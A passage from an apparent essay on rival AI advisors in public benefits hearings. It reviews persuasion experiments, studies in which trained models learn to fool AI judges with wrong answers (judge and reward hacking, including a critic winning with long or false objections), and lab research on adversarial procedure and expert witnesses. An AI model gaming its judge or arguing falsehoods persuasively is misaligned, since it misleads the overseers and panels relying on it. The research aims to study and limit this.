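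The rival of an AI arguing for a false answer would also usually have a specific false statement to refute. Jones and colleagues used an AI model to label more than 3,500 conversations from their experiments. AIs arguing for a false answer made at least one false statement in 94% of conversations, compared with 7% for AIs arguing for a true one. Persuaders almost never relied only on statements that were misleading but technically true. A penalty for proven false statements would therefore fall mostly on the side arguing for the false answer.

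But it would sometimes count against the honest side too. One question was which would be smoother, a billiard ball or the Earth shrunk to the same size. While defending the right answer, GPT-5 repeatedly put the height of Everest at about 0.15 millimetres on that scale, when it should be about 0.04. GPT-5 would have lost the debate under Irving and colleagues' rule that an agent loses if its opponent refutes any one of its points.

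The number of claims is another problem for the rival, because a claim usually takes longer to refute than to make. If the agency's advisor makes 37 claims and the claimants' advisor has time to answer ten, the panel may give the agency credit for the other 27. Limiting the number of claims each side may rely on would probably prevent this better than a time limit.

Hackenburg and colleagues also consider contests in which both sides have the best AI. The companies that build the systems would then have a lot of power, because they could decide which positions their models argue for. If one company supplied both advisors to the benefits panel, it could bias the hearing by making its models slightly less likely to argue that a public body made an error.

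### Training an advocate to win

In most of these studies, researchers only told general-purpose models to persuade. A company selling advisors could also train them to win with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answers that a judge, often another AI, scores highly. Because this training rewards whatever the judge accepts, right or wrong, it can teach the model to exploit the judge's mistakes (judge hacking).

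*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) gives a very small-scale example of a model learning to win a judge's approval with wrong answers. Wang trained two tiny models to solve school maths problems, with a fixed AI judge that saw each solution but not the correct answer. With one judge, the share of the smaller model's answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. With a weaker judge, acceptance reached 100% and accuracy fell to 2%. In one accepted solution, every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

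Wang tested two possible explanations for how fast and how far this goes. One is the gap in ability between the model and the judge, in which case the problem would get worse as models surpass the people supervising them. The other is the quality of the judge, whatever the model's ability. Wang compared pairings in which the judge was far ahead of the model with pairings in which its lead was smaller. If the gap set the pace, the judges with the largest leads should have held out longest. But in one planned comparison, the judge with the larger lead was fooled 3.5 times sooner.

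Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were fooled less by the end. This suggests that the judge's own quality explains the difference, but twelve combinations of judge and model were too few to rule out the gap between the two as the cause. In all but one combination, the judge was at least as large as the model, so the study provides little evidence about judges facing a much more capable advocate, as a lay panel would.

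### Adding a critic to the training

Supporters of debate hope that an opponent will expose the tricks that a lone model learns in training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this on competition-style maths problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and reward hacking is any gaming of the training signal.) One copy of a Gemini model wrote a solution, another copy argued that it was wrong, and a weaker model decided whether to accept it. The more often the judge accepted the solution, the higher the solver's reward and the lower the critic's.

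Without the critic, the solver's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. Adding the critic kept the judge reliable for much longer, and accuracy held up. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a model rewarded directly for correct answers. The stability matters more than this small gain, because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. A weaker judge was fooled faster, but letting the solver reply to the critic made up for this.

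However, the critic can also hack the judge. In preliminary runs, its criticisms grew longer and longer, and it won almost every time because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting criticisms to 150 words, and they consider judge hacking the likely default without such a limit. They acknowledge that a short limit can also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

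Kenton and colleagues also report that in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with false objections. They suggest that the results differed because the other study used problems that its model could already mostly solve, and then handicapped the model by limiting how long it could reason. That may be right, but Kenton and colleagues' own preliminary runs failed in much the same way. Both studies suggest that adding a rival limits judge hacking only if the rival is also constrained.

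Training against several different judges might help, since an argument that exploits one judge's weakness may fail with another. Wang found that, by late in training, three judges of similar size from different developers had lost between about 37% and 85% of their original ability to reject wrong answers. But he didn't test whether answers that fooled one judge also fooled the others. Many of the accepted answers were fluent solutions containing a mistake, and different judges may well all tend to accept those.

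Fifteen citizens chosen by lot are already a varied panel, but they also share weaknesses. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, flattery was the tactic most consistently linked to success, and people who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a subject were no harder to persuade about it. An advisor trained on past hearings could exploit such weaknesses, however carefully the organisers mixed each panel.

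## Laboratory tests of adversarial procedure

Since the 1970s, psychologists and economists have run laboratory experiments to test whether opposing advocates reveal more of the truth than a neutral investigator. The results are mixed and depend heavily on whether both sides can obtain the facts.

### Two voices and a first impression

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued that someone who investigates a case alone tends to settle early on a familiar explanation and then fit the remaining evidence to it. He thought that two advocates keep the case open for longer. *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decision Making* (Thibaut, Walker and Lind, 1972) tested this with decision-makers who were biased before they heard the case. Some heard the facts from two people, representing the adversarial model, and others heard them from one person, representing the inquisitorial model.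 The earlier bias influenced the final decision significantly less when two people presented the facts.

This is encouraging for a benefits panel, since some members will arrive expecting claimants to cheat and others expecting the agency to bully. But the experiment compared two presenters with one, and the single presenter couldn't question witnesses or decide where to look next, as a real inquisitorial judge does. The result therefore supports letting a panel hear two presenters, though it is little evidence about who should search the files. An official investigator could collect the evidence and two advisors could then present it.

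### What partisans look for and what they pass on

The same team next studied the stage before the hearing, when each side decides how hard to look for evidence and what to present. Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, asked 104 first-year law students to act as attorneys in an invented criminal case. The defendant had stabbed his friend with a piece of glass after the friend knocked him to the floor of a tavern, and the only issue was whether the stabbing was justified self-defence. The students had five chances to buy facts about the case, each costing more points than the last. They then chose which facts to send to the judge.

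Half the students represented a client and expected to earn more if that client won. The other half worked for the court and were told to help the judge reach "as fair and accurate a decision as possible". The researchers also varied the strength of each student's case by arranging for 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts the student found to favour that student's side.

In this experiment, partisan attorneys searched harder than neutral ones only when most of the facts were against them. With 25% of the facts in their favour, partisans bought about 26 facts each, compared with 20 for the neutral attorneys. With 50% or 75% in their favour, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. This only partly supports the claim by defenders of adversarial trials that partisans search harder and so uncover more.

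Partisan attorneys then passed on almost nothing that hurt their client. Lind and colleagues scored each student from 0, for sending the judge the same mix of facts the student had found, to 1, for slanting the mix as far as possible. Partisans averaged between 0.81 and 0.97, and neutral attorneys between 0.01 and 0.15.

The researchers matched students into pairs afterwards to see all the facts that would reach a judge. Every kind of pair presented between 18 and 20 different facts on average, with no reliable difference between them, so two partisans did not give the judge more information than two neutral attorneys. But the partisans did change the balance of the facts. The table shows the share of the presented facts that favoured one party, here called the client.

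| Who presented the facts | 25% of the facts found favour the client | 50% favour the client | 75% favour the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two neutral attorneys | about 25% | about 50% | about 75% |
| A partisan for the client and a neutral attorney | 33% | 60% | 88% |
| Two opposing partisans | 36% | 50% | 64% |

The number of facts each side bought explains most of the result when two partisans faced each other. A partisan with a weak case bought 27.5 facts on average, about 7 of them favourable. A partisan with a strong case bought 17, about 13 of them favourable. If each sends only the favourable ones, the judge sees 7 facts against 13, and the weaker side has 35% of the total instead of 25%. The weaker side gains because the stronger side stops buying sooner. If both had bought the same number, the judge would have seen the original balance.

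Lind and colleagues see this as a safeguard, because the first facts anyone finds may be unrepresentative, and two neutral attorneys would pass that distortion on to the judge. But if the first facts were representative, the judge sees a weaker version of the better case. In the benefits dispute, if three quarters of the available facts showed that the software was wrong, the panel would hear a mix closer to two thirds. That might not change a verdict that needs only a majority of the evidence, but it could if the panel had to be nearly certain. The study can't show how often verdicts would change, because it measured only the evidence sent to the judge.

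AI advisors may weaken both the distortion and the safeguard. The students stopped searching because they had to spend points to get facts. AI advisors can search much more easily, so two advisors with full access might each find every fact in their own favour, and the panel would then see the true balance of the evidence.

The middle row of the table is more worrying because a government might easily choose a similar arrangement, in which the agency sends an advocate for its software and citizens get a neutral AI explainer paid for by the state. In the experiment, a partisan facing a neutral attorney gained 8 to 13 percentage points, however strong the partisan's case was, so this arrangement could favour the agency even though it sounds fair. Lind and colleagues suggest using this imbalance deliberately when public policy favours one party, as it may favour a criminal defendant. For the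 benefits panel, this would mean giving the claimants the advocate and requiring the agency's advisor to be neutral.

### Advocates who believe their own case

Partisans sent the judge slightly more facts unfavourable to their own side when they faced another partisan than when they faced a neutral attorney. The researchers suspected that they did this by mistake. Students who overestimated how much of the evidence favoured their side also tended to pass on more of the evidence that didn't (the correlation between their estimates and the slant in their presentations was −0.60). Perhaps they were so keen to win that they misread damaging facts as helpful ones.

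Later work supports the idea that taking a side distorts a person's view of the case. In Spamann (2019), *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, law students randomly assigned to one side of a classroom argument became, within 40 minutes, too optimistic about that side's chances. Reminding them to be more neutral when predicting than when advocating did not help. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025) argues that an adversarial role skews legal actors' beliefs, judgments and interpretation of evidence.

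An advocate who sincerely misreads the evidence can be harder to catch than a liar, because there is no hidden knowledge for an opponent to expose. None of these studies involved AI systems, so they can't show whether an assigned side has the same effect on an AI advisor. Unlike a lawyer, an AI model can be copied, so organisers could test this by giving the same files to a second copy with no side to defend and comparing its reading of the evidence with the advocate's.

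### Private and correlated information

Lind and colleagues let both sides buy the same facts at the same prices, but in many disputes one side knows something the other doesn't. Block, Parker and colleagues (2000) built this into a game in *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes*. Two parties contested a sum of money, and a referee decided the outcome. The party who deserved to lose, called Mr. Wrong, held information that would discredit his case. In the adversarial version, the two parties controlled how facts were found and presented, and the referee stayed passive until the decision. In the inquisitorial version, the referee ran the investigation, and the parties were only witnesses with an interest in the result.

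The better procedure depended on what the opponent, Mr. Right, knew. When the damaging information was private, meaning that Mr. Right had no hint of what Mr. Wrong was hiding, the inquisitorial procedure revealed more and produced more accurate decisions. When the information was correlated, meaning that Mr. Right had a clue, the adversarial procedure did better on both counts. A plausible explanation is that an opponent always badly wants the answer but needs a clue to know what to ask. Kobayashi and Froeb had also concluded, from a theoretical model, that neither procedure is better in general.

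The benefits agency has secrets of both kinds. The averaging method is correlated information. Dana's advisor can ask where the 800 pounds in March came from, or why the same figure appears in every month of the year, without having seen the program. One bill reveals a little about the method, but 500 bills from a claimants' group, each showing the same earnings every month, would nearly reveal it.

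The officers stopped checking the bills two years ago, but this is private information, and nothing in Dana's papers shows it. Her advisor might ask whether the checks still happen, but it would have no particular reason to doubt them, and the agency's advisor would have no reason to raise the subject. An investigator who worked through every stage of the process and could question staff would be more likely to find out.

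An institution's information can also move from one category to the other. If the agency had to publish a list of its internal audits and changes of procedure, even without their contents, the claimants' advisor would see an entry about officers' checks from two years ago and know to ask for the document. Publishing the list would take the agency little effort and would give the advisor the kind of clue that made the adversarial procedure work in the laboratory.

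### When the decisive fact stays hidden

Neither procedure always brings out the truth. Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, studied proceedings that failed to reveal the decisive facts. Shin's model, described with the economic theories, predicts that adversarial judges should do well even then, because they can hold a better-informed party's lack of proof against it. The participants didn't reason that way. Block and Parker (2004), in *Decision making in the absence of successful fact finding*, report that inquisitorial decisions were more accurate when the decisive fact stayed hidden. The adversarial decision-makers were also more inclined to divide the money equally.

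Splitting the difference can produce more error than always ruling for one side, even though it feels fair to someone who can't tell who is right. In the invented 200 hearings that illustrated Shin's argument, nobody proved anything in 80, and a panel that found for the claimants in all 80 made only 10 mistakes. A panel that cancelled half of the bill each time would make Dana pay 1,200 pounds that she doesn't owe, and it would get all 80 cases half wrong, which is as bad as 40 complete mistakes.

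The participants in this experiment apparently didn't work out Shin's rule for themselves, so panel organisers would do better to state the burden of proof in the instructions.

### Experts who may lie

In the experiments so far, the advocates relied mainly on withholding information, but Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth?*, let competing experts lie. Their 324 participants, all students at an American university, answered two-choice maths problems from a college entrance test. They had 60 seconds per problem, gained 50 cents for a right answer and lost 50 cents for a wrong one. For each problem, the experimenter picked two participants as experts and showed them the correct answer. Each expert then told the others to choose "a" or "b".

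One expert earned 50 cents for every listener who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for every listener who didn't. The other had the opposite incentives. The listeners knew this, but not which expert was which. Economists call the experts' statements cheap talk because a false one carries no greater penalty than a true one. Game theory predicts that listeners will ignore them. Even agreement between the experts should prove nothing, since the listeners can't explain why one expert would have acted against his own interest.

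Boudreau and McCubbins's data support a weaker claim than their conclusion that competition alone improved decisions. Listeners gave more correct answers than a control group who worked alone, but their extra earnings, about 6 cents per problem, fell just short of statistical significance. The gain came mainly from problems on which both experts told the truth, where listeners were about 37 percentage points more likely to answer correctly. On the other problems, any gain was too small to rule out chance.

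The listeners seem to have assumed that experts who agreed must be right. This assumption worked because both experts lied about the same problem only twice. The expert who was paid for wrong answers sometimes told the truth anyway, for unclear reasons. In another version of the game, people who acted against their own interest told the experimenter they were bored, had made a mistake or wanted to see what would happen. An AI advisor trained to win would presumably have fewer such lapses, and GPT-5 had none in the persuasion experiments by Jones and colleagues. Listeners who depend on an opponent's occasional honesty would gain little from a contest between such systems.

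### Fines, checks and reasons

Boudreau and McCubbins then added rules to the competition. In some sessions, experts paid a fine for every false statement. In others, the experimenter checked the statements, either every time or depending on the roll of a die, and silently replaced any false one with the correct answer. Some sessions combined checks with a small fine for experts caught lying. In the table, the changes in truth-telling are relative to competition without these rules, and the changes in correct answers are relative to people who worked alone.

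| Rule added to the competition | Experts telling the truth | Listeners answering correctly |
|---|---|---|
| $15 fine for a lie | +44 points | +56 points |
| $5 fine | +45 | +50 |
| $1 fine | +41 | +51 |
| Every statement checked, no fine | +22 (could be chance) | +54 |
| Every statement checked, $1 fine | +46 | +58 |
| Half the problems checked, no fine | +5 (could be chance) | +23 |
| Half the problems checked, $1 fine | +41 | +46 |
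| Experts exchange reasons, no fine or check | −11 (could be chance) | +44 |

Surprisingly, a one-dollar fine worked about as well as a fifteen-dollar one. Each listener whom a lie turned from the right answer to the wrong one raised the lying expert's earnings by a dollar, from a 50-cent loss to a 50-cent gain, so misleading just two of the usual 11 listeners would more than cover the fine. Many experts told the truth anyway, perhaps because they expected to mislead nobody, or because even a small fine reminded them that lying was wrong. Such a reminder may not restrain a system trained to maximise a reward. For AI advisors, the penalty would probably have to exceed whatever a successful lie could win, which could be a great deal for an agency with thousands of bills at stake.

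Checks without a fine did little to make the experts honest, since an expert caught lying lost only the chance to mislead listeners. The checks helped listeners mainly because the experimenter had already corrected the statements, and some listeners ignored even the corrected ones. Boudreau and McCubbins mention an earlier experiment by Boudreau in which a single expert was certain to be checked and faced a two-dollar fine for lying, yet listeners answered only 83% of the problems correctly.

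The experimenter also knew every answer, so these checks never missed a lie or punished an honest expert. Boudreau and McCubbins compare them to cross-examination, but real cross-examination can make honest witnesses look dishonest, as in Fluet and Lanzi's model. A benefits hearing could come close to the laboratory's checks on questions that a document can settle, such as what Dana earned in March, but not on whether the software is fair.

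The exchange of reasons is the closest of these conditions to an AI debate. Each expert could speak up to three times, to give an answer with a reason and to respond to the other expert. The listeners read a transcript. One expert always told the truth and the other always lied, so their answers always conflicted. Listeners were still about 44 points more likely to answer correctly than people who worked alone, and they did better than listeners who had heard only the experts' answers. Charging the experts a dollar each time they spoke made no significant difference.

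These were maths problems, however, and a good reason can let a listener check the answer on the spot. Boudreau and McCubbins left it to later work to separate listeners who were good at maths from those who weren't. The claimants' advisor can divide 9,600 pounds by twelve to get the figure on Dana's record, and the panel can check the division. But if the advisors disagree about whether officers still check the bills, the panel can't verify the answer from either advisor's reasoning.

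### A rival without the records

Both experts in that experiment saw the correct answer, and both attorneys in the 1973 experiment could buy from the same stock of facts. When Block and colleagues kept the decisive fact entirely from one side, the advocates did worse than the neutral investigator. The claimants' advisor would face the same situation if the agency kept its records to itself.

Suppose 30 of 40 relevant documents suggest that the software is wrong and the other 10 suggest that it is right. If both advisors can read all 40 and each shows the panel everything that supports its side, three quarters of what the panel sees will count against the software. If instead the claimants' advisor has only its clients' own papers, which include 4 of the 30, the panel will see 4 documents against the software and 10 in its favour, and the agency will appear to have a much stronger case. A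 more capable model might argue better from the 4 documents, but it would still lack the other 26.

Fines for lying would not help, because the agency's advisor has told no lies, and its 10 documents are genuine and would pass any check. The penalties in Boudreau and McCubbins's experiment applied to false statements, and the experts who faced them could not stay silent. A rule for the benefits panel would also have to penalise the agency for withholding records. That is harder to enforce, because somebody first has to know that the records exist.

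Access to the agency's files would solve much of this. An AI advisor could make better use of that access than a human one, because it could quickly search a million case files that a claimant's lawyer might never finish reading. If the agency won't open its files to an opponent, perhaps because they contain other people's private details, an official investigator could search them and give both advisors the same results. None of the experiments described here combined an official investigator with rival advisors. Block and colleagues' game could be adapted to test this by letting the referee question both parties before they argue.

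## How jurors choose between experts who disagree

Jurors in many trials hear two experts contradict each other on a subject the jurors know nothing about. The benefits panel would face the same difficulty with its two AI advisors.

### A novice and two experts

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can be justified in trusting one expert over a rival. The novice has no opinions on the subject that she considers reliable, and she can't become an expert before she has to decide. According to *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, she could try to settle the issue herself or judge which expert is more reliable. Goldman takes the second approach, since experts know far more about the issue than she does. He considers five kinds of evidence of reliability: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and past record.

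Jurors can check some of an expert's claims, such as a person's earnings in March, but only experts can check others, perhaps including whether a sampling method is sound. When jurors can't check an argument, they can still notice that one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman calls this dialectical superiority and treats it as an inconclusive sign of greater expertise. Quick, smooth answers are a weaker sign, because a well-coached witness can give them too.

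When both experts are AI systems, fluency doesn't help the panel decide which to believe, since all such systems are fluent. The panel may learn more from unanswered objections than it would with human experts, but only if the two advisors are copies of one model and have the same files. Then neither knows more than the other, so if one keeps failing to answer, the most likely reason is that its case is weaker. If the agency's advisor is a better model or has more files, it may do better only because of the agency's budget.

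The novice might instead count how many other experts agree with each side. Goldman warns that a guru's followers add no weight to the guru's opinion, however many there are. Suppose an expert calls the software sound in 80% of the cases where it is sound and in 20% of the cases where it isn't. If a panel starts at even odds and hears her call it sound, the odds that it is sound should rise to 4 to 1, or 80%. If an equally good expert independently agrees, they should rise to 16 to 1, or 94%. But a follower who repeats whatever she says would agree even if she were wrong, so his agreement leaves the odds at 4 to 1. His agreement would also leave them there if he agreed with her only 40% of the time, provided he was equally likely to agree whether she was right or wrong.

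Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea, but objects that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions isn't true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. A panel could easily get matching answers from ten AI models and be more impressed than it should be if the models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the panel is 80% confident in one model's answer, and a second model agrees with the first 95% of the time when the first is right and 85% of the time when it is wrong. The second model's agreement should then raise the panel's confidence only to about 82%. These figures are invented, but developers could measure the real ones on settled disputes.

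Goldman regards credentials as another form of agreement, because the people who award them approve of candidates who share their methods and basic beliefs. An AI advisor's credentials would be its test scores. If both advisors are the same model, they have the same scores. A test of knowledge also doesn't show how honest a model is when it argues for an assigned side.

Evidence about experts' interests is often easier for a novice to get. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. If only one expert has a reason to mislead, the novice should trust the other. But both AI advisors have to defend an assigned side, so the panel has the same reason to discount each.

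Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be the best evidence. Few people today can say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there can see who predicted it correctly. A juror can't look up two witnesses' records during a trial. AI advisors have an advantage over human experts here, because organisers could run the same model on a thousand old disputes that later audits had settled. They would have to count how many of its claims were true, since the number of hearings it won would measure only its persuasiveness, and repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model. The persuasion experiments showed that a good record can also make an advisor more dangerous when it is wrong.

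### Doubting both experts

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court made trial judges responsible for keeping unreliable science out of court. The justices added that cross-examination and contrary evidence would still protect jurors from any unreliable science a judge let through. Psychologists have since tested whether an opposing expert does protect jurors.

Hans (2025), in *Juries Judging Science*, describes an experiment by Levett and Kovera (2008) in which members of the public read about a criminal case. A defence expert gave either high-quality or low-quality scientific testimony, and some participants also read testimony from an opposing prosecution expert. Those who did became more sceptical of expert testimony in general, even when the defence expert's evidence was good, and were more likely to find the defendant guilty. Participants noticed some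 difference between good and bad evidence, but the opposing expert didn't help them recognise the flawed evidence, whether or not the criticism dealt with its method.

Psychologists hoped that an opposing expert would make jurors trust good evidence more and bad evidence less, an effect they call sensitivity. Suppose that, in 200 invented trials, half the experts rely on a sound study and half on a flawed one, and jurors believe 70 experts of each kind. The jurors are right about 100 experts, the 70 sound ones they believe and the 30 flawed ones they don't. If an opposing expert makes them sceptical and they believe only 50 of each kind, they are still right about 100. If the opposing expert makes them sensitive and they believe 80 of the sound experts and 30 of the flawed ones, they are right about 150.

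General scepticism could still improve verdicts if most of the evidence in court were bad. But it helps any party whose opponent has good evidence. If the claimants' advisor produced a sound audit of the benefits software, the agency's advisor might only have to sound like an expert who disagrees, without refuting the audit, and the panel would fall back on its prior opinions or on the burden of proof.

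In *Expert Evidence*, Kovera traces the scepticism to two rules of thumb. Jurors assume that experts are "hired guns" who say what their clients pay for, and that when experts disagree, the scientific community has no settled view. *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science* (Levett, 2005) reports three further studies, using a sexual harassment trial, research on child witnesses and a murder trial. A traditional opposing expert again made jurors sceptical of all the experts. Levett tried to design better forms of opposing testimony, but concluded that they needed more research.

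Suspicion that experts are hired guns may even turn jurors against the better-qualified one. In an experiment described in *The Impact of Expert Witness Knowledge on Perceived Credibility*, mock jurors were more likely to accept an insanity defence after reading testimony from an expert with a master's degree than from one with a doctorate and years of experience. The paper suggests the hired-gun effect as one possible explanation.

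Similarly, hearing an expert explain how eyewitnesses make mistakes made jurors more sceptical in 10 of 12 early studies, according to a summary quoted in *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error*. Eight of the studies could also measure whether jurors became better at telling good eyewitness evidence from bad, and only two found an improvement.

However, an opposing expert can help jurors judge the evidence if the presentation is right. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, Kovera reviews her own and colleagues' work and reports one experiment in which this happened. The opposing expert used a visual demonstration to show jurors the flaws in the other expert's study and explain why those flaws undermined its conclusions. AI advisors could easily prepare such demonstrations, including the advisor with the weaker case, but the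 experiment didn't test what happens when both sides use them.

Other studies found that an opposing expert can counter specific forensic evidence. Hans cites one in which a defence expert neutralised the prosecution's fingerprint evidence, either by saying that the print was too poor to judge or by saying that it excluded the defendant. Testimony about the general error rates of fingerprint analysis was less effective. These results don't show that jurors can tell when an expert's influence is deserved.

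### Cross-examination

An opponent can also cross-examine the expert, which helps jurors notice some flaws but not others. Kovera, McAuliff and Hebert (1999) gave university students a case about a hostile workplace and varied the quality of the research behind an expert's testimony. In one comparison, the study measured something other than what it claimed to. Cross-examination didn't make the students better at telling good research from bad. It also didn't help people notice an unreliable psychological test in a 2019 experiment. But in a 2015 experiment, a scientifically informed cross-examination did help jurors see that a study lacked a control group.

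A missing control group may simply be easier to understand. In *I Spy with My Little Eye* (2010), 223 people eligible for jury service read testimony about a study of children's memory. Without help, they rated the study lower when it had no control group, but not when it mixed up two possible causes or when the experimenter could have biased the results. This suggests that an opponent's questions work best on flaws that jurors could almost have found themselves. The agency's averaging may be such a flaw, since everyone on the panel knows that people's earnings can vary from month to month.

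The questions also have to be good. In her review for the Association for Psychological Science, Kovera reports that American lawyers who read about the same workplace case rarely planned to ask about flaws in the study's design. They questioned the sound study as often as the flawed ones, and 95% said they would ask the judge to exclude the study, whatever its quality. An AI advisor would probably know more about research methods than these lawyers did, but if it works for one side, it has the same reason to attack sound evidence.

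In *Individual versus group decision making*, Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017) presented mock jurors with two opposing experts, one of whom relied on much stronger research. Every juror heard a cross-examination about matters such as the experts' credentials, and half also heard questions that exposed the flaws in the weaker expert's research. The additional questions helped individual jurors notice the difference in quality, which made them more likely to side with the stronger research.

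This is better news for rival advisors than the experiment by Levett and Kovera, but only the weaker expert faced questions about the research. In a real hearing, the opponent would also try to find or invent flaws in the stronger research.

The jurors then deliberated in groups. Groups were more likely to reach the accurate verdict when the jurors who already supported it talked more about the experts themselves, such as their credentials, relative to the research. Salerno and colleagues suggest that such arguments persuade people who don't find research convincing. A group can therefore reach the right verdict because some members accepted a poor reason for it, and those members would be no better able to judge the next dispute.

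### Who benefits from hearing two experts

The experiments in which Boudreau and McCubbins paid experts to mislead or inform listeners can also show which listeners gained most. In *Competition in the Courtroom* (2009), they split the listeners into halves by their scores on a standard American maths test. The lower half scored between the 27th and 87th percentiles nationally, and the upper half scored at or above the 91st. The researchers also separated easy problems, which most people got right on their own, from hard ones, which most people didn't. Listeners again won or lost 50 cents on each answer. The table gives their estimated average earnings in cents per problem, from an analysis of 2,754 decisions.

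| Condition | Lower-scoring listeners | Higher-scoring listeners | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No experts | 9 | 16 | 29 | 2 |
| Two rival experts | 7 | 19 | 25 | 13 |
| Rival experts, $1 fine for lying | 28 | 32 | 44 | 36 |
| Rival experts, every statement checked | 26 | 32 | 45 | 38 |
| Rival experts exchange reasons | 27 | 34 | 45 | 12 |
| Rival experts pay $1 each time they give a reason | 24 | 35 | 41 | 12 |

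Lower-scoring listeners who heard two rival experts earned about as much as similar people working alone. If they answered every problem, their earnings of 7 cents mean they were right about 57% of the time, compared with 69% for the higher-scoring group. Fines and checks helped both groups and left little difference between them.

The last two rows are the closest to an AI debate. Boudreau and McCubbins conclude that exchanging reasons closed the gap between the two groups of listeners. But when the experts had to pay to speak, the gap was 11 cents, compared with 12 cents when they gave no reasons. Only the 12-cent gap was statistically significant, which is poor evidence that the gap shrank.

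Exchanging reasons also helped only on easy problems. On hard ones, listeners earned 12 cents, about the same as the 13 cents they earned when the experts only announced their answers. Boudreau and McCubbins suggest that the reasons may have been too hard to follow, or that the experts accused each other of lying. Either could happen in a hearing about an automated institution. Explanations help most on questions the panel can nearly answer alone, rather than on the harder ones for which it most needs advisors.

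### What real verdicts show

Mock jurors have little at stake and usually see less evidence than real jurors do. Researchers who study real trials rarely know the right verdict, so some have compared the jury with the judge. Hans reports that Kalven and Zeisel, in *The American Jury* (1966), asked judges how they would have decided cases that juries had heard. Judge and jury agreed in 78% of criminal trials and 78% of civil ones. Eisenberg and colleagues (2005) repeated part of the study for criminal trials and again found substantial agreement. When judge and jury disagreed, the judge was usually the one who would have convicted. The strength of the evidence was the best predictor of the jury's verdict, and judge and jury were about as likely to disagree in complex cases as in simple ones.

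This is reassuring about juries, but it doesn't measure accuracy. Suppose 100 trials each have a right verdict, and judge and jury disagree in 22. One of them must be wrong each time, so they average 11 wrong verdicts each, even if they are right whenever they agree. If they also make the same mistake in 20 other trials, they average 31 wrong verdicts each and still agree 78% of the time. Some agreement is also due to chance. If the judge convicted 80% of defendants and the jury 70%, and both ignored the evidence, they would agree 62% of the time.

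Judges and jurors could easily make the same mistakes about science. Only 7.35% of American federal judges majored in science or technology at university, according to a survey that Hans cites. In an experiment that Kovera describes, judges were as likely to admit flawed research as sound research.

Hans argues that the judge is still the right comparison, because a judge would decide the case if there were no jury. She also points out that if jurors often misunderstood complex evidence, they would disagree with judges more often in complex cases. That is a good argument if judges understand the evidence. But if complex evidence confuses judges and jurors alike, and both then rely on the same impressions of the witnesses, they could keep agreeing while both made more mistakes.

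More direct evidence comes from Arizona, where jurors may question witnesses. Diamond and colleagues studied 50 civil trials there, in which jurors asked experts 257 questions. Only 5.8% were about an expert's credentials or experience. A third were about causes, and others asked how the expert had reached a conclusion. Recordings of the deliberations showed jurors discussing the content of the testimony, with those who understood it best helping the others. The benefits panel should have the same right, which would also help an advisor notice what the panel had misunderstood.

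Lempert reviewed 13 complex trials and rated 11 of the verdicts as highly or moderately defensible. He blamed the weaker verdicts mostly on lawyers and judges. An adversarial hearing relies on each side to correct false impressions left by the other, and in one asbestos case the defence failed to do so. The claimants' expert testified that their lung disease gets progressively worse, and the defence called nobody to explain that it varies from person to person. The jury therefore awarded damages as if every claimant would become as ill as the worst affected.

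Jurors in these studies also seem to learn from deliberating. Hans and colleagues gave mock jurors a case involving DNA from hairs and tested their knowledge of the science before and after they deliberated. People with less formal education understood less beforehand and gained the most from the discussion. This is one of the few experiments to measure understanding as well as verdicts, and it suggests that the benefits panel should deliberate even if that doesn't improve its vote. But the gain came from talking to other jurors, so it doesn't show that jurors learned much from listening to rival experts.

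### Disagreement that isn't there

Haw (2012), in *Adversarial Economics in Antitrust Litigation*, argues that lawsuits make small disagreements between economists seem important and settled issues seem deadlocked. American competition cases often depend on economists' testimony, for example about the boundaries of a market. When the economists appear deadlocked, the judge has to either decide the economics alone or leave it to a jury, and the court loses much of the benefit of having experts.

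The hearing's format hides how many experts hold each view. Suppose 95 out of 100 qualified statisticians think the agency's averaging is wrong for people with irregular work, and five defend it. Each side presents one expert, so the panel sees one against one, even if both experts are sincere. The panel lacks the information that Goldman's novice would get from other experts' opinions. The hearing may also mislead the panel, since jurors tend to take disagreement in court as a sign that the field is divided.

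AI advisors would make this worse. A party whose position is unpopular among scientists has to find a qualified person willing to defend it. An AI advisor will defend almost any position for almost nothing, so every settled question could have articulate defenders on both sides. The panel might doubt the agency if no respectable statistician would speak for it, but it can't learn anything from an AI advisor's defense.

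Haw examines reforms that would make expert testimony less adversarial, and proposes two that keep the rival experts but make the consensus view more likely to win. For the benefits panel, the simplest version would be to survey independent statisticians before the hearing and give the panel the result. The advisors could then argue about whether the majority was right, but neither could falsely claim that the field was evenly split. The organisers would still have to check that the statisticians had formed their views separately.

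### Neutral and jointly heard experts

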